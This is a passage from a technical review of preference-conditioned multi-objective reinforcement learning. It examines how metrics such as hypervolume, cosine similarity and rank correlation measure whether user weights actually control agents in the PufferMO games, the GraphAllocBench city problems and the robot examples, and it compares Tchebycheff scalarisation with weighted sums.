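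Costs and weights also can't guarantee an outcome. When Martinez-Baselga and colleagues asked for at least 1.5 metres between the robot and pedestrians, the closest approach averaged 1.16 metres. With the instruction "Drive carefully", the robot's speed nearly halved, but it passed closer to people, at 0.15 metres instead of 0.22. None of their 60 simulated runs ended in a collision, because the controller treats collision avoidance as a hard limit that no instruction can change. The supermarket robot's policy, by contrast, has only a large penalty for collisions. A request with a number in it, such as 1.5 metres, should also become a hard limit where possible. Cai and colleagues describe a design that passes such limits to the controller alongside the weights.

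## Measuring whether the weights control behaviour (the PufferMO experiment)

Researchers can easily run a policy at many weight settings in simulation, and most judge the results by hypervolume, sparsity or expected utility. De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested agents on three games with PufferMO, their multi-objective extension of a fast training library, and found that agents with no weight input sometimes get the best scores on these measures. They propose measuring the rank correlation between each weight and the return for its objective instead.

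### Good scores without control

The example of the delivery robot with a reversed slider showed that hypervolume and the usual version of expected utility can miss a complete failure of control. The next table adds other measures for three similar versions of the robot. The correct version follows whichever of A, B and C is best for the user's weights. The fixed version always follows B. The backwards version follows A when C is best, and C when A is best.

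| Version | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Expected utility of the set | Utility users receive | Average cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63 | 7.73 | 7.73 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Fixed | 56 | 6.50 | 6.50 | 0.88 | undefined |
| Backwards | 63 | 7.73 | 3.19 | 0.45 | −0.94 |

The fixed version gets 89% of the correct version's hypervolume with a single policy. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, hypervolume favours the middle of the Pareto front, which is where B is.

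Huang and colleagues designed several measures of control because hypervolume doesn't capture it. But they also use hypervolume to argue that their humanoids must be responding to the weights, since a policy that always returned half the maximum on all five objectives would score only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and theirs scored 3 to 10 times as much. This comparison doesn't establish that the humanoids respond to the weights, because a policy that ignored its weights and always returned 64% of the maximum on every objective would score about 0.11, as much as three of their four training methods did.

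Like the D3PO paper, Bonin and colleagues calculate expected utility from the return that each weight vector actually produces, which exposes the backwards robot. But this measures only how well the robot serves users on average, not whether they have any control over it.

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions. If $v^d_{(i)}$ is the i-th value when the N returns in the set are sorted on objective d, then

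$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(v^d_{(i)} - v^d_{(i+1)}\right)^2$$

A lower score is supposed to be better, because small gaps give users a finer choice. The correct and backwards robots both score 55. A robot with only two policies, returning (7, 6) and (7.1, 5.9), would score 0.02, although its users would hardly notice any difference between the two policies.

Cosine similarity does compare weights with returns. Basaklar and colleagues used it to train PD-MORL. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, Basaklar's team also used it to measure control, as did Yang and colleagues, who developed PCRL. It detects the backwards robot, but the fixed robot still scores 0.88, because B's balanced returns are never very far from the direction of the weights. It also doesn't show which objective the agent favours too much. With equal weights, returns of (7,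 3) and (3, 7) both score 0.93.

### Defining controllability

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changes in the weights produce the desired changes in behaviour. For objective d, they write it as

$$\mathrm{CO}^d = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\Delta^D}\left[f^d(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}})\right]$$

where $\mathbf{v}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the return that the agent produces under weights **w**, and $f^d$ is a score for how well the two match on that objective. Adding up the values for all objectives gives an overall measure.

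The definition doesn't specify $f^d$, but the paper names two properties $f^d$ should capture. An agent is predictable if its returns depend on the weights in a structured way, and distinguishable if different weights lead to measurably different returns. The fixed robot isn't distinguishable, but the backwards robot has both properties, so a useful score must also measure whether returns move in the right direction.

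Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, does this. Suppose a user tries speed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and gets speed returns of 2, 1, 5 and 9. From lowest to highest, the weights rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and the returns rank 2, 1, 3, 4. If δ is the difference between the two ranks at each of n settings, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

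Kendall's rank correlation is a simpler alternative. It is the number of pairs of settings in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 here. De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend Spearman's version when returns should also be roughly proportional to the weights, because it accounts for the size of the rank differences. But it doesn't account for the size of the returns themselves, so returns of 2, 1, 500 and 501 would also give 0.8.

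Even the correct delivery robot scores 0.94 at 30 evenly spaced slider positions, because it has just three policies and many positions are tied. Such ties are normal. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best attainable utility is a piecewise-linear function of the weights. A perfect agent's returns stay the same within each piece, so they change in steps.

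### Three games and three agents

The experiment compares three agents. The first is MOPPO, the algorithm behind AMOR, which receives the weights as an input. The second is MOPPO without that input, and the third is ordinary PPO, which learns from a single combined reward. Only the first can respond to a user, so a good measure of control should always distinguish it from the other two.

The games are Tetris, a version of Snake in which 256 snakes share a board, and a battle game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each game's reward was already a sum of several parts, so de las Heras Molins and colleagues made the games multi-objective by keeping the parts separate. They also switched on a penalty for dying in the multi-objective version of the battle game.

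The PufferMO experiment trained each agent 30 times on each game and kept the best run, judged by performance in the game and by the equally weighted return. It then tested MOPPO with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and ran the other two agents 30 times without weights. Each result is an average over 2,048 games of Tetris, 128 battles or 4 games of Snake.

| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
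|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.68 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO, no weight input | 0.118 | **0.0** | 5.71 | 0.646 |
| | MOPPO | **0.428** | 23.4 | **5.82** | **0.716** |
| Snake | PPO | **1.168** | 0.5 | **1.99** | **0.783** |
| | MOPPO, no weight input | 0.310 | **0.4** | 1.76 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.97 | **0.783** |
| Battle game | PPO | **1.330** | **0.4** | **2.31** | 0.788 |
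| | MOPPO, no weight input | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.764 |
| | MOPPO | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.69 | **0.848** |

PPO, which can't respond to weights, has the highest hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games. MOPPO scores slightly higher than the others on cosine similarity in two games and ties in Snake. It ranks last on sparsity by a clear margin in every game, because the agents that ignore weights produce nearly the same returns every time.

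In the battle game, PPO scored a hypervolume of 1.330 out of a possible 1.331. The maximum is 1.1³ because de las Heras Molins and colleagues rescaled the returns to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 below the worst value on each of the three objectives. PPO must therefore have come close to the best recorded return on all three at once. Most users would be better off with PPO than with MOPPO, whatever weights they wanted. It is reasonable for PPO to score higher on hypervolume and expected utility here, but those scores should not be taken as evidence of control.

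PPO trained without the penalty for dying, so its score on that objective may be misleading. PPO could still have learned to survive, since a dead player can't earn other rewards. But if the software recorded no penalties for PPO's deaths, the score would be too high. The paper doesn't make clear whether those penalties were recorded.

### Some weights work and others don't

The next table shows MOPPO's rank correlation for each objective, next to the reward for a single event.

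| Game | Objective | Reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | 0 to 1 | 0.87 |
| | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| | Rotating pieces | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions | −1 per collision | 0.96 |
| | Eating food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| | Eating corpses of other snakes | 0.01 | −0.66 |
| Battle game | Gaining experience | 0.0017 | 0.74 |
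| | Avoiding death | −1 per death | 0.52 |
| | Destroying towers | 4.53 | 0.06 |

All three weights work in Tetris. In Snake, the collision weight works almost perfectly, but raising the weight on corpses makes the snakes eat fewer of them. The average of the three Snake correlations is 0.05, which, taken alone, would suggest that the weights have no effect. This is a strong reason to report each objective separately.

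With only 30 settings, correlations between about −0.36 and 0.36 could be due to chance, so the results for food and towers are not clear evidence of an effect. The paper marks the correlation of 0.52 for avoiding death as significant at p < 0.001, but with 30 settings the p-value would be about 0.003, which is still good evidence.

The correlations for each game all come from one selected training run. De las Heras Molins and colleagues had 30 runs of each agent but don't report how much the correlations varied between them. In a different run, the tower weight might have worked, or the collision weight might not have. They also leave the correlations blank for the two agents that ignore weights, because those agents' returns can't depend on the weights. Pairing those agents' 30 results with the weight vectors would have shown how large a correlation can arise by chance.

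They suggest that the reward design, the training or the game itself could explain the weak and reversed correlations. The reward sizes are an obvious possible cause. In Snake, food is worth ten times as much as a corpse. With weights of 0.9 on corpses and 0.1 on food, a corpse adds 0.009 to the weighted reward and food adds 0.01. A snake that follows its weights should therefore still prefer the food.

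Small rewards can also weaken the training signal. MOPPO trains on a mixture of episodes with different weights. Eating a corpse changes the weighted reward by 0.01 when all the weight is on corpses, while a collision changes it by 1 when all the weight is on collisions. Episodes with all the weight on corpses may therefore have had little influence on the network. AMOR reduced this problem by scaling each reward first, whereas de las Heras Molins and colleagues kept the original sizes so that they could reuse existing training settings.

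Towers may have the opposite problem. One tower is worth about as much as 2,700 units of experience, so even a small weight can make towers worth attacking, and raising that weight further may change little. In Tetris, the rewards also differ by up to a factor of 100, but a player can collect the small ones much more often.

Tetris was also the only game for which de las Heras Molins and colleagues tuned MOPPO's training settings, and its agents trained for 3 billion steps, compared with 500 million for Snake and 150 million for the battle game. The Tetris weights might work better because of this extra tuning and training, rather than because the game is easier to control.

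### Changing the weights in the middle of a game

De las Heras Molins and colleagues also changed the weights during a game of Tetris. For the first 500 steps, about half a minute, MOPPO had weights of 0.5 on dropping pieces quickly, 0.5 on clearing several lines and 0 on rotation. Then they moved all the weight to rotation. The agent soon began to rotate pieces much more often, without any retraining.

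The agent's behaviour took a moment to change. They attribute the delay to the network's memory, which carries information from earlier steps, but they didn't test a network without memory. The demonstration covers one game and one extreme change in the weights. It shows that the agent can respond to new weights partway through, but not how well it would handle smaller changes.

### Why training speed matters

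An experiment with 30 runs per agent is practical only if training is fast. De las Heras Molins and colleagues argue that slow software has led researchers to test their methods on a few simple problems and develop complicated algorithms to compensate for the lack of data. PufferMO extends PufferLib, an open-source library for fast simulation and training. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) reported that each of the library's 12 built-in environments ran at a million steps per second. Puffer AI's *PufferLib 3.0*, which describes the version that PufferMO builds on, reports that training now reaches up to 4 million steps per second on a single graphics card.

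With PufferMO, one training run takes about 3 minutes for Snake, 4 for the battle game and 17 for Tetris. If all three agents take equally long to train on each game, the experiment's 270 runs add up to about 36 hours. At AMOR's five days per run, they would take nearly four years.

Simulating a robot's physics is much slower than simulating Tetris, but it is also getting faster. *MO-Playground* runs a simulated cheetah at about 83,000 steps per second, compared with 3,600 for an earlier hypernetwork method. It also trained a humanoid on six objectives in just over two hours. Across five standard robots, it was 26 to 271 times faster than the earlier method.

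However, those speed-ups measure how long each method took to reach a given hypervolume, and a robot that responded to its weights in reverse would reach it just as quickly. Faster training makes it practical to test every weight on many runs, but researchers still have to do those tests.

### What a perfect agent would score

De las Heras Molins and colleagues call it a natural assumption that the return for an objective rises with its weight. The following argument and examples, which don't come from their paper, concern whether this holds for an agent that always follows the best policy for its weights.

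Suppose one objective has a weight of α, and the others share the remaining 1 − α in fixed proportions. Let x be the return for the chosen objective and y the average of the other returns in those proportions, so that the utility is αx + (1 − α)y. Now raise the weight from α to β, so that all the other weights shrink in proportion. If (x, y) is the best available result at α and (x′, y′) is the best at β, then

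$$\alpha x + (1-\alpha)y \ge \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)y', \qquad \beta x' + (1-\beta)y' \ge \beta x + (1-\beta)y$$

Multiply the α inequality by 1 − β and the β inequality by 1 − α, and add the results. All the terms with y and y′ cancel, which leaves

$$(\beta - \alpha)(x' - x) \ge 0$$

Since β is larger than α, x′ can't be smaller than x. So a perfect agent's return for an objective never falls when that objective's weight rises and the other weights shrink in proportion. Such an agent exists in principle because, as Roijers and colleagues note, a problem with fixed weights always has an optimal policy.

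With two objectives, the other weight always shrinks in proportion, because it is the only one left. With three or more, the user can also reshuffle the other weights, and then the guarantee fails. Suppose an agent can choose between two policies with returns of (5, 10, 0) and (4, 0, 10):

| Weights | Utility of (5, 10, 0) | Utility of (4, 0, 10) | Return for the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
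| (0.1, 0.9, 0) | **9.5** | 0.4 | 5 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 1.0 | **8.8** | 4 |

The weight on the first objective doubles, but the return on that objective falls from 5 to 4. The agent is still behaving correctly, because the user now cares much more about the third objective, and the policy that is better for that objective is slightly worse on the first.

A perfect agent can therefore score well below 1. This one has a rank correlation of only about 0.10 for its first objective when weights are spread evenly over the whole simplex. The agent in the battle game, with a correlation of 0.06 for towers, might also be responding correctly to the weight, or it might be ignoring it. We can't tell which from the correlation.

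A strongly negative correlation is harder to reconcile with a perfect agent, whose rank correlation over the whole simplex can't be negative. Drawing weights evenly from the simplex is equivalent to drawing one objective's weight and then, independently, the proportions in which the others share the rest. For any fixed proportions, a perfect agent's return on that objective can't fall as the objective's weight rises, so its average over all proportions can't fall either. Thirty evenly spaced vectors only approximate the whole simplex, but that is unlikely to explain a correlation of −0.66.

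So something other than reshuffling made the snakes eat fewer corpses. The agent may have learned badly. But the proof also covers only a single agent in an environment that doesn't change with the weights. In Snake, every snake in a test game follows the same policy with the same weights, so changing the weights also changes the competition. Even snakes that each played perfectly might then eat fewer corpses when they all valued corpses more.

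### Choosing the test weights

A fairer test is to raise one weight and shrink the others in proportion. Huang and colleagues tested their humanoids this way, setting each weight to 15 values between 0.05 and 0.95. Jiang and colleagues also raise one weight at a time for their ordering score, but they draw the other weights at random.

The proof still doesn't fully cover the humanoids, because their reward for following walking commands has a fixed weight that the user can't change. Suppose the style weights sum to 1 and the task weight is fixed at 1. One policy returns 5 for a style objective, 5 for the other styles and 0 for the task, while another returns 4, 2 and 2.5. With a weight of 0.1 on the first style, the first policy scores higher, at 5.0 against 4.7. With a weight of 0.5, the second scores higher, at 5.5 against 5.0, so the return for that style falls from 5 to 4 as its weight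 rises. Many robots have a reward with a fixed weight, and researchers who test them shouldn't treat every such drop as a failure.

There is also a check that works for any two weight vectors. If **v** is the best return for **w** and **v**′ is the best for **w**′, then **w** · **v** is at least **w** · **v**′, and **w**′ · **v**′ is at least **w**′ · **v**. Adding these gives

$$(\mathbf{w}' - \mathbf{w})\cdot(\mathbf{v}' - \mathbf{v}) \ge 0$$

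In the example with three objectives, the weights change by (0.1, −0.9, 0.8) and the returns by (−1, −10, 10), so the dot product of the changes is 16.9. A perfect agent passes this check for every pair of settings, even when the return for one objective moves the wrong way. An agent that ignores its weights scores zero apart from noise, so the size of the result matters too. The check doesn't show which weight is at fault, so the separate correlations would still be needed. The check also has to use the same reward units and discounting as training.

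### How large the effect is

A rank correlation of 1 could still describe a slider that barely changes anything. Huang and colleagues therefore also measure how much the return for an objective changes per unit of its weight. They average the slope between neighbouring settings, but because their settings are evenly spaced, everything between the two ends cancels:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{J(0.95) - J(0.05)}{0.9}$$

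Here J is the return, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In one version of the PufferMO humanoid, the higher weight gave the higher return in about 89% of pairs for both arm swing and smoothness. But the slope was 0.70 for arm swing and only 0.17 for smoothness. A user could reliably control both, but changing the arm-swing weight would have a far more visible effect.

They also measure leakage, the average size of the slopes for the other four objectives when one weight rises. Selectivity is the slope for the objective whose weight rises divided by the leakage, with both averaged over all five weights. In the table, one method combines the rewards before training the critic, and the other combines the advantages, as MOPPO does. ProtoMotions and MimicKit are independent frameworks for training simulated humanoids.

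| Framework | What the method combines | Hypervolume | Own slope | Leakage | Selectivity | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Rewards | 0.316 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.76 |
| | Advantages | 0.109 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 2.16 | 0.41 |
| MimicKit | Rewards | 0.238 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| | Advantages | 0.298 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.87 |

Combining advantages gave less leakage in both frameworks, but in ProtoMotions it also halved the effect of the weights, and the humanoid followed its walking commands much less well. The hypervolume ranking differs between the two frameworks, so neither method is better in general.

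Leakage isn't always a fault, either. When one weight rises, the others shrink, and a good agent should give up some return on those objectives if they conflict with the first. The correct delivery robot switches from policy C at a speed weight of 0.05 to policy A at 0.95, gaining 10 units of speed and losing 10 of safety. Its selectivity is therefore 1, lower than that of any humanoid in the table, even though no robot limited to these policies could serve its users better under a weighted sum.

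## More objectives and larger problems (GraphAllocBench)

The PufferMO games have three objectives each, and most of the robots have two. Jiang and colleagues built GraphAllocBench to test preference-conditioned policies on problems of adjustable size and difficulty. They used it to retest envelope Q-learning, PD-MORL and Pareto set learning (the hypernetwork method), and added their own algorithm, PCPL-PPO.

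### A city with adjustable problems

The agent runs a simulated city, dividing resources such as water, food and labour among demands such as a food bank. Each demand needs particular resources, so the links between demands and resources form a graph. At each step the agent picks a demand and adds or removes one unit of production, or changes nothing. It observes the current allocation and the user's weights.

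Each objective is a formula applied to the production levels, and researchers can write almost any formula they like. In the easiest problem, each of two objectives pays 10 log(P + 1) for P units of its own demand. The other 18 problems are harder in different ways:

| Problems | Demands | Objectives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | None (smooth, convex Pareto front) |
| 1a–1c | 2 | 2 | Rewards that oscillate, stay flat or jump |
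| 2a–2c | 5 | 2 | More demands to choose from |
| 3a–3b | 5 | 5 | Rewards that are usually zero |
| 4a–4b | 5 | 5 | Demands that need different resources |
| 5a–5e | 5 | 3 to 5 | Random links and objectives, longer episodes |
| 6a–6c | 100 | 5 | A graph with 100 resources |

Jiang and colleagues could work out the true Pareto front for the first 16 problems, so they report hypervolume there as a share of the best possible value. They also add two measures.

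The share of non-dominated solutions is the percentage of weight settings whose outcome isn't dominated by any other setting's. Suppose the delivery robot returned (6, 5) at equal weights and (7, 6) at a speed weight of 0.6. A user who wanted equal weights would get more of both objectives by entering 0.6. A low share means many users are in this position. But a robot that always follows B scores 100%, because identical outcomes don't dominate each other.

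The ordering score does test whether the agent follows its weights. It sweeps one weight from 0 to 1, draws the others at random, and calculates the rank correlation ρ between that objective's returns and a sorted copy of them. The score is (ρ + 1)/2, averaged over sweeps and objectives, so 1 is perfect order, 0.5 is no relation and 0 is reversed. Comparing with a sorted copy doesn't penalize ties, so the correct delivery robot, whose rank correlation was 0.94, would score 1. But averaging can hide a reversed weight, as with PufferMO's Snake agent, whose average corresponds to an unremarkable 0.53.

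### Four algorithms on 16 problems

Jiang and colleagues trained each algorithm five times per problem, for up to a million steps. These are the averages over the 16 problems:

| Algorithm | Share of ideal hypervolume | Non-dominated solutions | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope Q-learning | 0.38 | 41% | 0.76 |
| PD-MORL | 0.49 | 61% | 0.82 |
| Pareto set learning | **0.78** | 54% | 0.88 |
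| PCPL-PPO | 0.70 | 61% | **0.91** |

The two older algorithms, which did well on Deep Sea Treasure and Fruit Tree, do much worse on coverage here, even though Jiang and colleagues tuned them separately for each problem. Pareto set learning has the largest hypervolume on ten problems and PCPL-PPO on five.

Sudden jumps in the rewards lower performance even in a tiny city. PCPL-PPO covers 100% of the ideal hypervolume on the easiest problem but only 70% on 1a and 1b, which have the same graph. When a reward spikes at one production level, a small change in the weights can require a completely different allocation, and a network that responds smoothly to its inputs tends to miss that change.

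Sparse rewards are worse. Suppose an objective gives no reward for the first five units of a demand. The agent should produce either well over five units or none, but it often produces a few, which uses up resources for no reward. Problem 1c combines sparse rewards with gaps in the Pareto front. No algorithm covers more than 28% of the ideal hypervolume there, and the results vary widely between runs. On Problem 2b, PCPL-PPO gets stuck in local optima (allocations that small changes can't improve) and covers 60%, while Pareto set learning covers 91%.

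The measures disagree most when there are five objectives:

| Problem | Algorithm | Share of ideal hypervolume | Non-dominated solutions | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Pareto set learning | 0.58 | 16% | 0.81 |
| | PCPL-PPO | 0.81 | 38% | 0.93 |
| 3b | Pareto set learning | 0.20 | 9% | 0.61 |
| | PCPL-PPO | 0.30 | 26% | 0.83 |
| 4a | Pareto set learning | 0.99 | 22% | 0.98 |
| | PCPL-PPO | 0.84 | 30% | 0.86 |

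Pareto set learning has high coverage only on problem 4a, although Jiang and colleagues describe its results on all three problems as high coverage with few non-dominated solutions. On 4a, the weights also move the returns in the right direction almost every time, but 78% of the settings give an outcome that another setting would improve on. None of the four algorithms gets more than 30% non-dominated outcomes on this problem, so the problem itself is probably part of the reason.

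A method can also have a good ordering score and a poor policy. On 3b, PD-MORL has the highest ordering score of the four, 0.84, but covers 1% of the ideal hypervolume.

### A rule that can select policy D

PCPL-PPO doesn't maximise a weighted sum. It uses a version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. This rule starts from an ideal point **z**, which combines the best return available on each objective separately. It measures how far a policy falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and scores the policy by the largest result:

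$$T_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) = \max_i\ w_i\,(z_i - v_i^{\pi})$$

The lowest score wins. The delivery robot's ideal point is (10, 10), which no policy reaches. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), the rule selects D:

| Policy | Return | Shortfall | Weighted shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (0, 8) | 8.0 |
| B | (7, 6) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 3.2) | 3.2 |
| C | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.0 |
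| D | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | (1.6, 1.6) | **1.6** |

The rule selects C for speed weights from 0 to 0.17, then D up to 0.33, B up to 0.77 and A up to 1. A user can now reach every policy on the Pareto front by moving the slider.

Here, however, the weights specify which shortfalls the user will tolerate, rather than exchange rates or target proportions. D falls short by 8 on speed and 2 on safety, a ratio of 4 to 1, because safety has four times the weight. The choice also depends on the ideal point. If the designer wrongly believed that a safety return of 12 was possible, the same weights would select C. PCPL-PPO has to estimate the ideal from the best values it has seen so far, so the meaning of a weight can change during training.

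If only average returns matter, a random mixture of B and C still beats D, with a score as low as 1.39. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can also reach such mixtures, but point out that the user has less control over the result. With a weighted sum, every mixture of B and C has the same utility at a speed weight of exactly 4/11, and no mixture is best at any other weight. Under Tchebycheff scalarisation, each mixture is best at different weights.

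### Why the score doesn't split over time

A weighted sum of total returns equals the total of the weighted rewards, so an agent can add up its score step by step. It can't do this with the Tchebycheff rule, because that rule takes a maximum. Suppose the robot is halfway through a delivery, with equal weights and the same ideal point. It can finish quickly, for (5, 1), or carefully, for (1, 4).

| Collected so far | Total if quick | Largest shortfall | Total if careful | Largest shortfall | Better choice |
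|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (10, 2) | 8 | (6, 5) | 5 | Careful |
| (1, 5) | (6, 6) | 4 | (2, 9) | 8 | Quick |

A weighted sum scores the quick finish higher in both cases, 3.0 to 2.5. Under the Tchebycheff rule, the right action depends on what the robot has already collected, which an ordinary Q-learning agent doesn't record. Hayes and colleagues suggest adding the rewards collected so far to the agent's observation. This makes the problem larger, and it isn't always enough. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example with random outcomes, in which the agent has to meet a threshold on one objective and save time. Both routes to the second decision give zero reward, so the extra information doesn't distinguish them, and the agent learns the wrong policy.

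Non-linear rules can also break reward shaping, where designers add small hints to the reward to speed up learning. Under certain conditions, the hints don't change which policy is best for an ordinary agent. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this may no longer hold once a non-linear rule is applied to the total, and suggests treating the hints as a separate objective.

The city problems mostly avoid the difficulty. Their objectives depend on the current allocation, so PCPL-PPO can apply the whole rule at each step, and the test measures only the final allocation. Applying the rule at each step doesn't work for a robot whose energy use adds up over a whole journey.

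### Smoothing the maximum

The maximum is also hard to train on, because only the worst objective affects the update. When another objective becomes the worst, the direction of the update jumps. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

$$S_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - v_i^{\pi})}{\mu}\right)$$

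The smoothing parameter μ sets how closely the smooth rule approximates the true maximum. For convex problems, reaching ten times the accuracy takes roughly 100 times as many steps with the original rule and about 10 times as many with the smooth one.

Too much smoothing brings back the weakness of the weighted sum. At weights of (0.2, 0.8), D scores 1.67 and C scores 2.00 when μ is 0.1, so D is selected because lower is better. When μ is 1, D scores 2.29 and C scores 2.13, so D is no longer selected at those weights, though it still can be at (0.25, 0.75). When μ is 10, no weights select D. Lin, Zhang and colleagues prove that the rule can reach the whole front if μ is small enough, but the right value depends on the problem. On five engineering design problems, the best of the four values they tried ranged from 0.01 to 0.5.

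A smooth rule also lets reinforcement learning avoid the time problem. Near any given policy, it behaves like a weighted sum with temporary weights. If the robot currently follows C and the user's weights are (0.2, 0.8), the temporary weights are about (0.93, 0.07) when μ is 0.5, because speed is so far behind. The agent can make a small ordinary update with those weights and recalculate them. Kubo and colleagues train a conditioned policy this way. On eight tasks with discrete actions, its hypervolume had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods, compared with 4.25 for a weighted-sum version. Its lead in expected utility was much smaller (3.1 against 3.9) and within the margin of error.

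*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) adjusts μ during training. μ falls on a fixed schedule but rises again when too many pairs of objectives have conflicting gradients. In the main test, a wheeled robot searches for objects while exploring the area and staying out of sight. The method's hypervolume averaged 0.291 over eight weight settings, compared with 0.200 for the best baseline and 0.122 for the unsmoothed rule.

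The adaptive smoothing explains little of this gain. With μ fixed at 5 and everything else unchanged, the hypervolume was 0.290. Without the step that removes conflicting parts of the gradients, it fell to 0.187. The scores don't show that the robot followed its weights. Murillo-González and colleagues compare hypervolume separately at each setting, and the hypervolume of a single policy is the product of its gains over the reference point. By that measure, the delivery robot should follow B even for a user who puts 0.9 on speed. Their method also trains a new policy for each set of weights, and they name a preference-conditioned version as future work.

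### More coverage, less obedience

For the three problems with 100 demands, Jiang and colleagues compare three versions of PCPL-PPO. The plain version takes the whole allocation as input in one list of numbers. The other two use a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between demands and resources and then pools it into a summary. One pools by taking averages and maximums, and the other uses attention, where the importance of each part of the graph is learned and depends on the user's weights. The table shows averages over five runs of 3 million steps.

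| Problem | Network | Hypervolume (millions) | Non-dominated solutions | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | Plain | 3.6 | 20% | **0.86** |
| | Graph, average and maximum | 9.3 | 13% | 0.72 |
| | Graph, attention | **14.2** | 16% | 0.67 |
| 6b | Plain | 4.2 | 16% | **0.87** |
| | Graph, average and maximum | 7.9 | 11% | 0.74 |
| | Graph, attention | **14.6** | 17% | 0.70 |
| 6c | Plain | 7.9 | 13% | **0.82** |
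| | Graph, average and maximum | 25.2 | 14% | 0.63 |
| | Graph, attention | **33.7** | 15% | 0.54 |

On every problem, the network with the most coverage follows its preference weights least. An ordering score of 0.54 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.08. On 6c, someone who judged by hypervolume would choose the attention network, whose weights would, on average, give them almost no control over the agent.

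The increase in hypervolume from 3.6 million to 14.2 million makes the improvement in returns look larger than it is, because with five objectives, returns 32% higher on each are enough to produce it. Still, 32% is a lot, and many users might accept weaker control in exchange. Jiang and colleagues don't report the utility at the requested weights, which would show whether those users are better off.

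The plain network seems to find allocations that match the weights but are far from the best available. This describes the result more than it explains it. A lack of information about the weights probably isn't the cause, since the attention network receives them at the start, during pooling and again at the end. The weights may instead have less effect on the returns when the allocation is already good. The objectives on these problems resemble those of the easiest problem, where the second unit of production adds about 4.1 to the return and the twenty-first adds only 0.5. When returns are high, small errors in the allocation can put them in the wrong order, and a rank correlation counts a tiny reversal the same as a large one.

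Training may also have stopped too early. A network could first learn allocations that suit all preferences and only later learn to tailor them to each one, so the ordering score would recover with more training. The lower score may also be partly correct, because the sweeps draw the other four weights at random, and even a perfect agent can lose points when those weights change. Nobody has computed the true Pareto front for these problems, so a perfect agent's score is unknown and could be below the plain network's 0.86.

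The published averages aren't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations. Ordering scores for each objective at several points in training would help, as would the size of each weight's effect. The trade-off is also not general, since on the 16 smaller problems the two algorithms with the most coverage also have the highest ordering scores.

The number of objectives isn't the main obstacle by itself. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues gave each objective its own demand and raised the number of objectives from 5 to 20, and the ordering score was still 0.89 at 20. But this is the easiest possible arrangement, because the agent only has to produce more of whatever has the larger weight. In the 100-demand problems, by contrast, the five objectives depend on shared resources in complicated ways.

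### The arithmetic of many weights

Even when the weights still let a user control the agent, adding objectives makes it harder to cover the possible weights in training and testing. With D objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are $\binom{D+9}{10}$ possible settings. The last column of the table assumes that training draws weights uniformly from the simplex, as AMOR and PCPL-PPO do.

| Objectives | Settings in steps of 0.1 | Draws in which one weight exceeds half |
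|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 100% |
| 3 | 66 | 75% |
| 5 | 1,001 | 31% |
| 7 | 8,008 | 11% |
| 9 | 43,758 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 20,030,010 | 0.004% |

At one second per test, covering the grid would take 12 hours for nine objectives and 232 days for 20.

The percentages follow from the fact that, under uniform sampling with D objectives, a given weight exceeds t with probability (1 − t)^(D−1). Two weights can't both exceed one half, so the chance that one of them does is D/2^(D−1). With many objectives, uniform sampling therefore produces mostly balanced requests, while people often want one thing above all. AMOR has seven objectives, so only about one training episode in 140,000 has a weight above 0.9. With this many objectives, uniform draws hardly ever produce extreme weights, even though in theory they cover the whole range, as Bonin and colleagues recommend. It would therefore make sense to draw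 extreme weights more often.

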